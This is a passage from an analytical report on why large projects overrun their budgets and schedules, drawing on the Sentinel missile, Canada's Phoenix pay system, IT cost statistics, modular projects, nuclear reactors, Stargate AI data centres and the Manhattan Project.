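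The pattern goes back at least to the 1950s. Marshall and Meckling, economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, found that early cost estimates for aircraft and missiles were usually far too low, with the largest errors for weapons that needed the biggest technical advances. In *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), Peck and Scherer examined 12 programmes and found that development cost 3.2 times the original estimate on average and took 36 percent longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) suggests that the problem has lasted because the department has to secure funding years ahead, before it knows whether a design will work, and programmes hurry to sign large contracts to avoid losing the money to someone else.

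### Sentinel

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has been in service for about 50 years. The programme includes new missiles, new software and the replacement of more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities across five states, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026).

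Development of the Sentinel nuclear missile began in September 2020. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that costs had grown beyond a legal limit, which forced a review. Sentinel was then on track to cost about $160 billion, well over twice the original estimate, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). The Pentagon decided Sentinel was too important to cancel, but withdrew its approval for development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme.

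Nobody has a reliable figure for Sentinel's cost. The Air Force has estimated at least $141 billion. GAO's comparison puts the total at $129 billion, up from about $94 billion at the start. That cost ratio of 1.37 is below the average of 1.52 for defence projects in the Oxford data, but the estimate is still changing. New figures were not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026).

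Officials blame the construction work rather than the missile. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build 450 new silos instead. Up to 120 may need land the Air Force does not own, and it has had to reopen an environmental review it finished in 2023. The delays could keep Minuteman in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, so the Air Force will have to make its supply of parts for Minuteman test flights last longer.

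A readiness score would not have caught this problem, because a concrete silo is a proven technology. What the planners needed to know was the condition of 450 particular silos, and a survey of a few dozen might have told them. The Air Force says that building new silos avoids the unpredictable cost of digging out and refitting "450 unique structures" (

a phrase from the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*). That reasoning was just as sound in 2020.

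The missile and its software are also far from finished. More than five years after development began, only four of Sentinel's 15 critical technologies were mature. If each of the other 11 independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 11 would be ready is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31 percent. Programmers had written about 18 percent of the code by January 2026. They had added little since late 2024 because they had gone back to settle what the software must do.

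The test schedule looks better than it is because the Air Force has changed what counts as the first flight. It now plans that flight for 2027, a year earlier than in its previous plan, but the missile will take off from a pad above ground. The first launch from a silo, which was the original "first flight", has moved from March 2028 to the spring of 2030, about six years behind the original plan. The pad launches should still reveal faults in the missile earlier. White, who runs the programme, told Defense One (2026) that GAO's criticism "does not reflect where we are today" and expressed confidence in the new schedule and cost. The Air Force aims to restart full development in December 2026 and to field the first missiles in the early 2030s.

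### How one fault can spread

One wrong assumption about old silos affected Sentinel's land, permits, schedule and spare parts. *The empirical reality of IT project cost overruns* argues that a similar process explains the most extreme overruns in IT.

The study covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and the rest from companies. For the 4,677 with usable cost data, the median cost ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. Cost ratios above 2 fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3. (The paper's figure is 2.3 because its version of the formula has an exponent one higher.) With an exponent of 1.3, about 41 percent of the projects that reach a given ratio in the tail go on to exceed twice that ratio, a smaller share than under the later estimate of 0.92.

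An exponent of 1.3 implies a finite mean, yet the paper also claims that the average IT overrun "does not exist". This claim rests on the far end of the tail, where the exponent drops below 1 if the fit starts at a ratio somewhere between 7 and 19. The evidence there is thin, because the main fit uses 495 projects and its formula implies that only about 95 of them passed a ratio of 7.

The sample also contains few very large projects. The median estimate was $0.7 million and the largest was $594 million, so no project began with a megaproject's budget. The worst ratio, 280, came from a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The researchers found similar tails among small, medium and large projects. But the average estimate was only $6.6 million, so even the largest third must include projects estimated at less than $20 million.

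To explain the tail, the researchers simulated an IT project 5,000 times, as follows:

1. They created 300 components that should each cost one unit, for a planned total of 300.
2. They linked the components at random. Nothing depended on 148 of them, and between one and five others depended on each of another 150. The last two had 25 and 75 dependents.
3. They picked one component at random and multiplied its cost by a random number of up to 280, the worst ratio in the real data.
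4. They multiplied the cost of every component that depended on the faulty one by the same number, then did the same for the components that depended on those, until the fault had nowhere left to spread.
5. They added up the costs and divided by 300 to get the cost ratio.

Suppose the faulty component costs 10 units instead of one. If nothing depends on it, the project costs 309 units, a ratio of 1.03. If it is the component with 75 dependents and the fault spreads only to those, 76 components cost 10 units each and the ratio is 3.3. If the fault spreads to half the system, the ratio is 5.5. The original fault is the same in each case, so a manager who looked only at the faulty component could not tell whether the overrun would be small or disastrous.

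The simulated system has 450 links among 300 components, an average of 1.5 dependents each. When the average is above one, a fault can spread through much of the system because each affected component passes it to more than one other on average, while below one the fault usually dies out. Removing the links from the two most connected components would lower the average to about 1.2, which would make cascades smaller but not prevent them. Dividing the system into modules with few links between them would also help.

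The simulated costs followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, close to the real 1.3, but the simulated tail began at a ratio of 29, while the real one began at 2. Every simulated project also had a fault. Even a fault that affected nothing else produced an average overrun of about 46 percent, whereas the typical real project met its budget. The simulation resembles the real data too loosely to support the researchers' suggestion that managers' efforts to contain overruns may have little effect. They based that suggestion on the fact that the simulation left those efforts out and still resembled the data. They acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects, so it is plausible but not established.

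Their practical advice holds whatever the exact shape of the tail. Before work starts, managers should find the components that many others depend on and give those components extra money and attention.

### Why extra staff may not help

People who build linked components have to coordinate with one another, which limits how much extra staff can help a project that has fallen behind. Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". *Brooks's law* holds partly because newcomers need training from the people who are already behind, and partly because the number of possible conversations grows faster than the team.

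In a team of n people, each person can talk to n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and has to spend one of those hours with each colleague.

| People | Pairs | Hours left for other work, whole team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 310 |
| 20 | 190 | 420 |
| 30 | 435 | 330 |
| 40 | 780 | 40 |

Doubling the team from 10 to 20 raises its output by about a third, and growing the team much beyond 20 reduces output. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents if each had to consult all the others.

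Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It does not apply to work that people can divide into independent pieces, such as picking cotton. It is also weaker early in a project, when newcomers have time to make up for the hours spent training them. Most large teams also do not need every pair of people to talk. If the 30 people in the table formed five teams of six, and only the team leaders talked across teams, there would be 85 pairs instead of 435. That would leave 1,030 hours for other work instead of 330. This works only if components that depend on each other mostly belong to the same team.

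### Phoenix

The managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system protected its budget and schedule in ways that harmed the public servants who relied on it. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the project began in 2009, when the federal government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies about C$22 billion a year. The government also planned to centralise pay services for nearly half of those organisations, which had previously processed their own pay.

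In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed functions and reduced testing instead of asking for more money, and they later cancelled a trial in one department.

When Phoenix went live in February 2016, it could not process requests for retroactive pay, and the department already knew about many of its critical weaknesses, according to audit findings quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’*. The auditors found that nobody had tested the system properly and that the executives had either misunderstood or ignored the warnings, Global News reported. By 2018 the failure had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and caused financial trouble for tens of thousands of employees.

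Phoenix would have looked like a success if judged by its budget when it opened. Its failure would probably not have shown up in the 2022 IT study either, because the study leaves out maintenance and later reinvestment and does not measure whether a system works. About half the projects in that study met their budgets, but the data don't show how many did so by leaving out something users needed.

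The *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018) says that the auditors could establish how Phoenix had failed but not why nobody had stopped it. The budget gap in 2012 was an obvious moment to stop it. The executives treated the budget as fixed and the software's functions as adjustable, even though the government still had to pay people retroactively if the software couldn't.

Ten years after the launch, the government is still clearing a backlog of pay transactions. The number waiting at the central pay office fell by 412,000, or 65 percent, between January 2018 and March 2026, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). That implies about 222,000 remain, which would take more than four years to clear at the same average pace.

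A preliminary estimate cited in the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026) puts the cost of the replacement, Dayforce, at more than C$4.2 billion, excluding departments' own spending on the move. All departments are due to switch by March 2031. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* warns that errors in the backlog could carry over to Dayforce. It also found little progress in simplifying the government's pay rules, so the department is customising Dayforce at an extra cost of almost C$4 million a year. In January 2026 the department shortened the rollout by about three years, which may limit the cost but leaves less time to clear the backlog and test the new system.

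### Delivering a small version first

GAO's proposed remedy is to deliver a *minimum viable product*, the smallest version users would find worth having, and then improve it in stages. Developers would leave immature technology for later versions. Sponsors would review the case for the project at least every six months and hold back most of the money until users have confirmed that a design works.

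Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 30 percent chance of containing a flaw that would make it useless. If the developers find the flaw only at the end, the expected waste is $3 billion. If a first version costing $2 billion would reveal it, the expected waste falls to $0.6 billion. Building in stages might add $1 billion to the cost of a programme that succeeds, or $0.7 billion on average, which brings the expected loss to $1.3 billion, still less than half of $3 billion. But if the first version would not reveal the flaw, staging adds $1 billion without preventing any waste, and the expected loss rises to $4 billion.

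The evidence that this works for weapons is limited. GAO drew its advice from 14 leading companies, which it chose partly because they were innovative and financially successful. It did not compare them with companies that used the same methods and failed. Only 16 of the 48 weapons programmes it reviewed had produced, started or planned a minimum product that met all of GAO's criteria.

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset for US soldiers, was one that did try. The Army developed three versions between 2018 and 2025, wrote the software in short cycles and collected feedback from soldiers. In its scorecard, GAO credits the programme with developing a minimum product. Yet the Army built almost 10,000 headsets that it will never field. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and most of the headsets will go into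 storage. The programme cost an estimated $1.8 billion.

GAO blames the Army for applying the method only minimally. This risks making the advice impossible to refute, since critics can say of any failed programme that it did not follow the method closely enough. But the specific criticism is fair, because collecting feedback does little good if production goes ahead regardless. Soldiers disliked the first version in field tests, the Army did not field-test the second, and it made thousands of both. The third version still did not fix the weight or the poor performance in low light.

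The case is somewhat stronger for software, which developers can change without taking anything apart. *The empirical reality of IT project cost overruns* summarises a comparison of 42 software projects by Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen. Projects that used flexible methods, such as delivering in stages, needed on average 9 percent more effort than estimated, and projects that completed each phase before starting the next needed 29 percent more. The median delay was 6 percent for both groups. The sample is small, the data came from interviews with managers, and teams may have chosen flexible methods for easier work. A flexible project can also meet its estimate by dropping features, as Phoenix did.

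The comparison also does not show whether delivering in stages prevents extreme overruns. The 2022 study could not test this because its data do not record which method each project used.

What is built first therefore matters. Launching Sentinel from a pad will test the missile, but the Air Force will learn nothing from it about the cost of 450 silos. It could learn about that cost from the full-scale prototype silo it is also building. A useful first version of Phoenix would have paid one department for several months, including its retroactive pay, while the old system was still running.

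## Judging how much of the work is repetition

The Air Force can learn a great deal from a prototype silo because it plans to build 450 like it. The more of a project consists of repeated units, the sooner its managers can compare the cost of a finished unit with the estimate for the rest. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, the paper behind the 23-type comparison above, argues that building from repeated standard units is a main reason some kinds of project keep to their budgets and others don't.

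### Modules and learning rates

A *module* is a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another and weakly on the parts of other units. Flyvbjerg and colleagues take this definition from Baldwin and Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) and give the example of a shipping container. Workers can pack it however they like, and any port can load it, as long as the outside follows the standard. Faults tend to stay inside a single module but can spread through a tightly linked IT system.

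Repetition also lets small errors cancel out. Suppose a solar farm has 100 identical arrays, and the cost of each has a standard deviation of 30 percent. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the whole farm is 30 ÷ √100, or 3 percent. But if a quarter of the variance comes from something all the arrays share, such as the price of steel, the standard deviation for the farm is 30 × √(0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 100), or 15 percent, and adding more arrays would barely reduce it. A flaw in the design of the array is worse, because it adds to the cost of all 100.

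Builders also get faster and cheaper with practice. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by 20 percent each time total production doubled. The percentage fall in unit cost per doubling is the *learning rate*, and the pattern is known as Wright's law:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × (1 − r)^d, where d = log₂ n.

Here r is the learning rate and d is the number of doublings from one unit to n. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put typical rates between 5 and 30 percent. The table gives the cost of the latest unit as a percentage of the first unit's cost.

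| Units built | Doublings | 5% learning rate | 20% learning rate | 30% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| 8 | 3 | 86 | 51 | 34 |
| 32 | 5 | 77 | 33 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 60 | 11 | 3 |

If unit cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, ten doublings cut it to about 11 percent of the original. A solar panel factory can reach ten doublings, but a country building eight reactors gets only three.

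Wright's law is hard to confirm. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that solar panels have a learning rate of 20 percent, that production doubles about every three years, and that costs fell by 90 percent in the past decade. These figures are inconsistent, because at that pace production would double about 3.3 times in a decade, which would cut costs by only about 52 percent. A 90 percent fall would take more than ten doublings. Either production grew much faster or something else, such as subsidies, also lowered prices. Cheaper panels also sell better, so some of the growth in production is a result of falling costs rather than a cause.

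A project can run over budget because its planners assumed learning that didn't happen. Suppose a government plans eight reactors, expects the first to cost $10 billion and assumes a 20 percent learning rate for the others. The budget comes to about $53 billion. If the builders learn nothing, the eight will cost $80 billion, a cost ratio of 1.5, even though the estimate for the first reactor was right.

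### Testing modular projects against the rest

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call something *modular native* if it consists of standard modules from its conception. Solar cells make up a panel, panels make up an array, and arrays make up a farm. They put four of their 23 project types in this category and compared them with the other 19.

| Group | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Share with a ratio above 1.5 | Tail exponent |
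|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind, electricity transmission, pipelines | 612 | 1.12 | 8% | 2.63 |
| All other types | 10,399 | 1.54 | 19% | 0.97 |

By the Pareto formula, 16 percent of the modular projects that reach any given level in the tail also exceed twice that level, compared with 51 percent of the others. An exponent above 2 also means that the average of many projects settles near a stable value. A company building 100 wind farms could budget for the average overrun and expect lower overruns on some to offset higher ones on others. With an exponent of 0.97, the average never settles, so the same strategy could fail because of a single project.

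Much of this contrast comes from IT, which accounts for 5,360 of the 10,399 non-modular projects and is the only project type for which Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an infinite mean. Even dams and nuclear plants, which are far from modular, have finite means. Without IT, the non-modular group's mean ratio falls from 1.54 to 1.33, but the share of its projects with ratios above 1.5 stays at 19 percent, so the modular group would still look clearly better.

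The exponents are also hard to interpret without knowing where each tail begins, and the paper describes the tail only as the 5,596 projects that went over budget. If the fit started at a ratio of 1.0, an exponent of 0.97 would put 67 percent of over-budget projects above 1.5. The paper's table shows about 1,993 projects above that level, or 36 percent. The paper does not say how the 5,596 projects divide between the modular and non-modular groups, but under any split, between 35 and 39 percent of the non-modular ones must be above 1.5. So the fit either starts at a higher ratio or describes most of these projects badly.

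The choice of where the tail starts can change the exponent substantially. *The empirical reality of IT project cost overruns* gives an exponent of 1.3 for projects that cost more than twice their estimate, but it rises to 2.2 if the tail includes every project that went over budget. An exponent of 0.97 can't describe that whole tail, because it would predict that 51 percent of the over-budget projects cost more than twice their estimate. In the same data, the figure was 26 percent, or 495 of 1,870 projects, according to *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023).

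The exponent of 2.2 is not far from the 2.63 reported for modular projects, so it matters where each tail starts. If one tail started near the budget and the other much higher, part of the gap between the exponents would come from that choice. The comparison of means and of shares above 1.5 doesn't depend on the starting point.

The four modular types are the top four in the ranking by mean cost ratio, and the researchers named them after seeing the ranking. If they had named these four in advance, finding them all at the top would have been striking evidence, because there are 8,855 ways to choose four types from 23. Choosing the top four afterwards guarantees that the group will have a lower mean than the rest.

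Solar and wind are fairer evidence, since almost anyone would have called them modular without looking at the costs. The chance that two types picked in advance would both land in the top three by luck is about 1 in 84. The outside study of 662 energy projects also found that solar was the least risky to build. But 437 of the 612 modular projects are pipelines, for which the evidence is weaker. Pipelines had a mean ratio of 1.14 and roads 1.15, with almost 10 percent of each above 1.5. Flyvbjerg and colleagues class roads as partly bespoke, meaning made to fit one place, so if their theory is right, pipelines should have done noticeably better than roads.

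No one measured how modular the projects were, either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say no accepted method exists, and ask other researchers to develop one. Solar farms may also keep to budget because they are quick to build, or because their owners have built many before. A better study would score each project for repetition before looking at its costs, and compare projects of the same type, such as bridges with standard spans and bridges with custom ones.

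### Why practice has not made reactors cheap

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology whose unit costs rise as more of it is built. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say this has generally happened, even in China, and attribute it to bespoke construction. That explanation fits France less well, because one utility ordered the reactors there in standard series. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler found that they still became more expensive per unit of capacity as the programme went on. But the reactors in each series were larger than those in the last, so the builders were repeating less than the word "standard" suggests.

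South Korea may be an exception. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs there had fallen over time. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently checked, and that the study left out interest during construction. The first objection is more serious for Korea, because leaving out interest would distort the trend only if building times or interest rates had changed much. Until someone audits the figures, Korea is a reason to think that reactor builders can learn, but weak evidence of how much.

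American nuclear records suggest that learning is so hard to find because ordinary bad management could easily wipe out the savings it brings. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compare two cost models of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. The well-run version cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months. The version based on median American experience cost $2.53 billion, 74 percent more, and took 98 months. One study they review found that construction costs fell by 7 percent each time a design firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, a firm's tenth plant would be 21 percent cheaper than its first.

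Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the growth in American reactor costs came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the parts of the work that repeat. Regulators also ordered design changes while plants were under construction, so crews had to redo work instead of repeating it. Savings from practice may also not have reached the buyer. A government study of 67 reactors found statistically significant learning only where the owner managed its own construction, and those plants cost 35 percent less. But an earlier study of 46 reactors found higher costs at the six plants that utilities had both designed and built themselves, so it is far from clear that owners should build in-house.

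Forsyth and colleagues then model who caused the extra cost of the median plant, $1.31 billion including interest, and who received the money.

| Party | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management firms | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Lenders | 0% | 18% |

The owner pays the whole cost at first. If a supplier finds an error in a drawing, for example, the owner pays the designers to correct it, the supplier for lost factory time, the site crews for waiting and the lenders for the delay. Under fixed-price contracts, some of the loss moves to firms that did nothing wrong. In the model, construction subcontractors earn $61 million less than they would if they paid only for overruns they had caused. Under contracts that reimburse costs and add a percentage,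 they earn $5 million more, but nobody has much reason to save money.

These shares are illustrations rather than measurements. Lowering the assumed skill of the subcontractors from medium-high to medium raises their share of the blame from 26 to 38 percent. The model also assigns the regulator the blame for all the rework caused by unfinished designs, which understates the designers' share. But the chain of payments is realistic, and it suggests that a reactor's parts are poor modules, since one bad drawing can stop work at several firms at once.

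### AI data centres

An AI data centre looks much more like a solar farm, because builders put up nearly identical halls and fill them with identical racks of chips. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list data centres among the modular types they would like to test, and some of the largest are now far enough along for an early check on whether they are keeping to schedule.

Stargate is a $500 billion programme to build data centres for OpenAI, and the site furthest along is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe is building the site, and Oracle owns the chips. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI, draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates the first land clearing to May 2024 and estimates when each of the eight buildings began running. The power figures cover only the computers, not cooling.

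| Buildings | Running by | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW |

Construction at Abilene has been very fast. The site took about two and a half years to become the third-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, whereas HS2 will have spent at least 20 years under construction by the time it opens in full. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that 12 months passed between the start of building work at Abilene and the announced opening of its first phase, the shortest time Cleanview has measured.

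Company announcements were somewhat optimistic about timing. Crusoe declared the first phase, buildings 1 and 2, "live" on 30 September 2025, but Epoch AI thinks the second building was not fully running until December. Building 4 was due by late March 2026, according to a regulatory filing. It looked finished by then, but in late April Oracle still described only 200 megawatts, or two buildings' worth, as operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group then moved its estimated date for the first four buildings from 1 April to late May, and for the last two from July to November. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that even after the site began running, it went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment.

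The gaps between successive pairs of buildings shrank from 150 days to 110 and then 52, as we would expect if the crews were learning. But several buildings were under construction at once, and Epoch AI estimated the final date by assuming that building 8 would take as long as building 3 had from a similar stage. The costs can't show whether the crews were learning either, because Epoch AI puts the cost of every building at $3.9 billion.

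A second Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is much further behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, all ten buildings were due in the second half of 2026, but satellite images from April showed work on only one of six cleared plots. SynMax, which analysed the images, thought 2027 was realistic for the first building. The companies denied any delay. Epoch AI expects the tenth building to start running in November 2028, which would make the campus about two years late. However, the 2026 date may have applied only to the first building, since state filings put completion of the last two in spring 2028. If so, the delay so far is closer to months than years.

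The problem at a third site, in New Mexico, is power, which its builders plan to generate on site with natural-gas fuel cells. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian trade report, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that gas supply problems could delay the 2.45-gigawatt campus by one to two years. In September Oracle warned its partners that power might come late but kept its opening date, according to 정's Korean news report *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected a very large amount of computing capacity there by the end of 2028.

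A wait for power may have slowed Abilene too, although Epoch AI does not give a cause. The first two buildings could use a 200-megawatt substation built in 2022 and later expanded. The others needed a new one-gigawatt substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026, when building 3 already seemed to have all its equipment.

Data centre projects across the industry face similar obstacles. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that the firm Sightline Climate found 26 percent of 110 large projects due in 2025 were late, and expected 30 to 50 percent of those due in 2026 to be late too. Sightline blamed shortages of power and equipment, and local opposition. Its forecast may have been optimistic, because only 5 of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 were under construction. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data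 centres, and Epoch AI also reports opposition to a site in Michigan.

If a builder's plans change, another company can use a data hall with few alterations, whereas a half-built reactor is worth little to anyone else. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A cost ratio doesn't capture this advantage of repeated halls.

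Anyone judging such a plan should therefore look hardest at the parts that do not repeat. Suppose a $10 billion campus consists of eight halls at $1 billion each and a $2 billion power supply. If the halls overrun by 10 percent and the power supply by 75 percent, the total is $12.3 billion. The power supply was a fifth of the budget but causes about two thirds of the overrun. It affects the schedule even more, because all eight halls have to wait for it. If a $3.9 billion building like those at Abilene lost its value evenly over five years, each month it stood finished without power would cost $65 million. The owner could avoid much of that loss by securing the power before ordering the chips, but if the power then arrived early, the campus would start later than it could have.

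## The Manhattan Project: paying for several routes at once

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had little of the repetition that helps solar farms stay on budget. In 1942 its engineers had to design factories around processes that had worked only in laboratories, if at all, and GAO would have called nearly all the technology immature. The project still produced a working bomb in about three years, at more than four times the estimated cost.

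### What Roosevelt was told

In June 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, sent President Roosevelt an $85 million plan. According to Reed, a physicist who studies the project's documents, it covered a reactor, a heavy water plant and three kinds of plant for separating uranium, one of them only a pilot. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the plan predicted a bomb by early 1944.

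Six months later the estimate had risen to $400 million. The committee in charge, which Bush chaired, explained the increase in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). Scientists now thought a bomb would need more than twice as much material. Bush had also hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two, but had dropped only one. Roosevelt approved $500 million in late December, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

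By the end of 1945 the project had spent $1.89 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Consumer prices rose by about 8 percent between 1942 and 1944, the year of heaviest spending, so the total was about $1.75 billion in 1942 prices.

| Baseline | Amount | Cost ratio | Ratio with inflation left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's plan, June 1942 | $85 million | 20.6 | 22.2 |
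| Committee's estimate, December 1942 | $400 million | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Roosevelt's approval, December 1942 | $500 million | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because the June plan was for a smaller programme and the $500 million was an approved sum rather than a forecast. Its ratio of 4.4 is worse than the average of 3.33 for nuclear waste stores, the worst project type in the Oxford table above. Counting costs only up to August 1945, when the fighting ended, would still give a ratio of about 4.

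The committee admitted that it could not estimate the cost "even approximately because of the many completely unknown factors". General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, had asked scientists in Chicago that October how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb needed. They replied that they were probably right within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

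The committee's date estimates were much more accurate than its cost estimates. It saw an extremely small chance of starting regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. This was about 18 months later than Bush had promised in his June plan, but only weeks later than the committee had thought likely.

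Groves said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because "time was more important than money". The United States could afford this because the whole project cost a little under 1 percent of the country's war spending, according to Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

### Four routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and ordinary chemistry can't easily separate it from the rest, so engineers had to exploit a tiny difference in mass. The project ended up paying for four routes:

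- *Electromagnetic separation*, at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter particles more.
- *Gaseous diffusion*, at Oak Ridge's K-25 plant, pushed uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross more readily.
- *Thermal diffusion*, at the S-50 plant next to K-25, heated uranium in tall columns so that the lighter form gathered near the heat.
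- *Reactors* at Hanford, in Washington state, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a different element that chemists could then extract.

The committee's estimates for building each plant can be compared with the construction costs in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), which come from the official history. The comparison does not adjust for inflation.

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 | Actual construction cost | Ratio |
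|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $150 million | $458 million | 3.1 |
| Plutonium | $100 million | $340 million | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic | $10 million | $301 million | 30 |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $16 million | 0.8 |
| Thermal diffusion | None planned | $11 million | |

The $10 million for the electromagnetic plant would have bought only a pilot plant, which Groves expanded into a full factory. That expansion accounts for about a third of the growth in the table. Most of the rest came from diffusion and plutonium plants that the committee had already planned to build, so paying for several routes made the project expensive but does not by itself explain why the estimate was so wrong. Only the heavy water plants cost less than forecast. They were a backup in case graphite did not work in the reactors, and the project made little use of them during the war.

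If Groves had backed only one way of enriching uranium, he would probably have chosen the wrong one. In November 1942 a group of industrial engineers reviewed the methods and judged that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success. They thought the electromagnetic method would be impractical unless each unit's capacity rose about fivefold. But the diffusion plant still had no working barrier in the late summer of 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *Downgrading K-25*, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

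The uranium plants began as competing methods of enrichment but ended up working in sequence. In 1943 Groves removed the most troublesome part of the planned gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, and gave the rest the easier job of supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12, which he doubled in size. In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested that thermal diffusion could also supply partly enriched uranium. The project had rejected that method at the start, but the Navy had kept studying it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, which together became S-50. By April 1945 the uranium went from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12.

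The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* shows that running the plants together was an improvisation, although the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* describes them as designed for it. The department adds that all three were needed to make enough uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war. The thermal plant contributed little, and one estimate, reported in Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)*, is that it made the uranium available a week sooner. It cost $16 million including operations, when the whole project was spending about $12 million a week, so the cost was not extreme even for a gain of one week.

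### Two surprises in 1944

Los Alamos had planned to use plutonium in a "gun" design, which brings two pieces of material together to start a chain reaction. But plutonium atoms sometimes split without being hit, a process called *spontaneous fission*, and release neutrons. If these neutrons were too common, the reaction would start before the pieces met and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory's first measurements came from tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. In April 1944 it received the first plutonium made in a reactor, and this plutonium split spontaneously five times as often. Further measurements confirmed this, and by July the staff knew that the plutonium gun would never work.

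The project now had too little uranium for its bomb design, and it was building a huge plant to make plutonium that the design could not use. It could still use the plutonium because Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on implosion, a much harder method that compresses the material instead. The Department of Energy notes that implosion had received low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical. Within two weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. In case the measurements were wrong, he told Groves that the staff and equipment for the plutonium gun should stay available for a month, so that work could restart quickly. Implosion took another year, and Groves reluctantly agreed to use up scarce plutonium on a full test.

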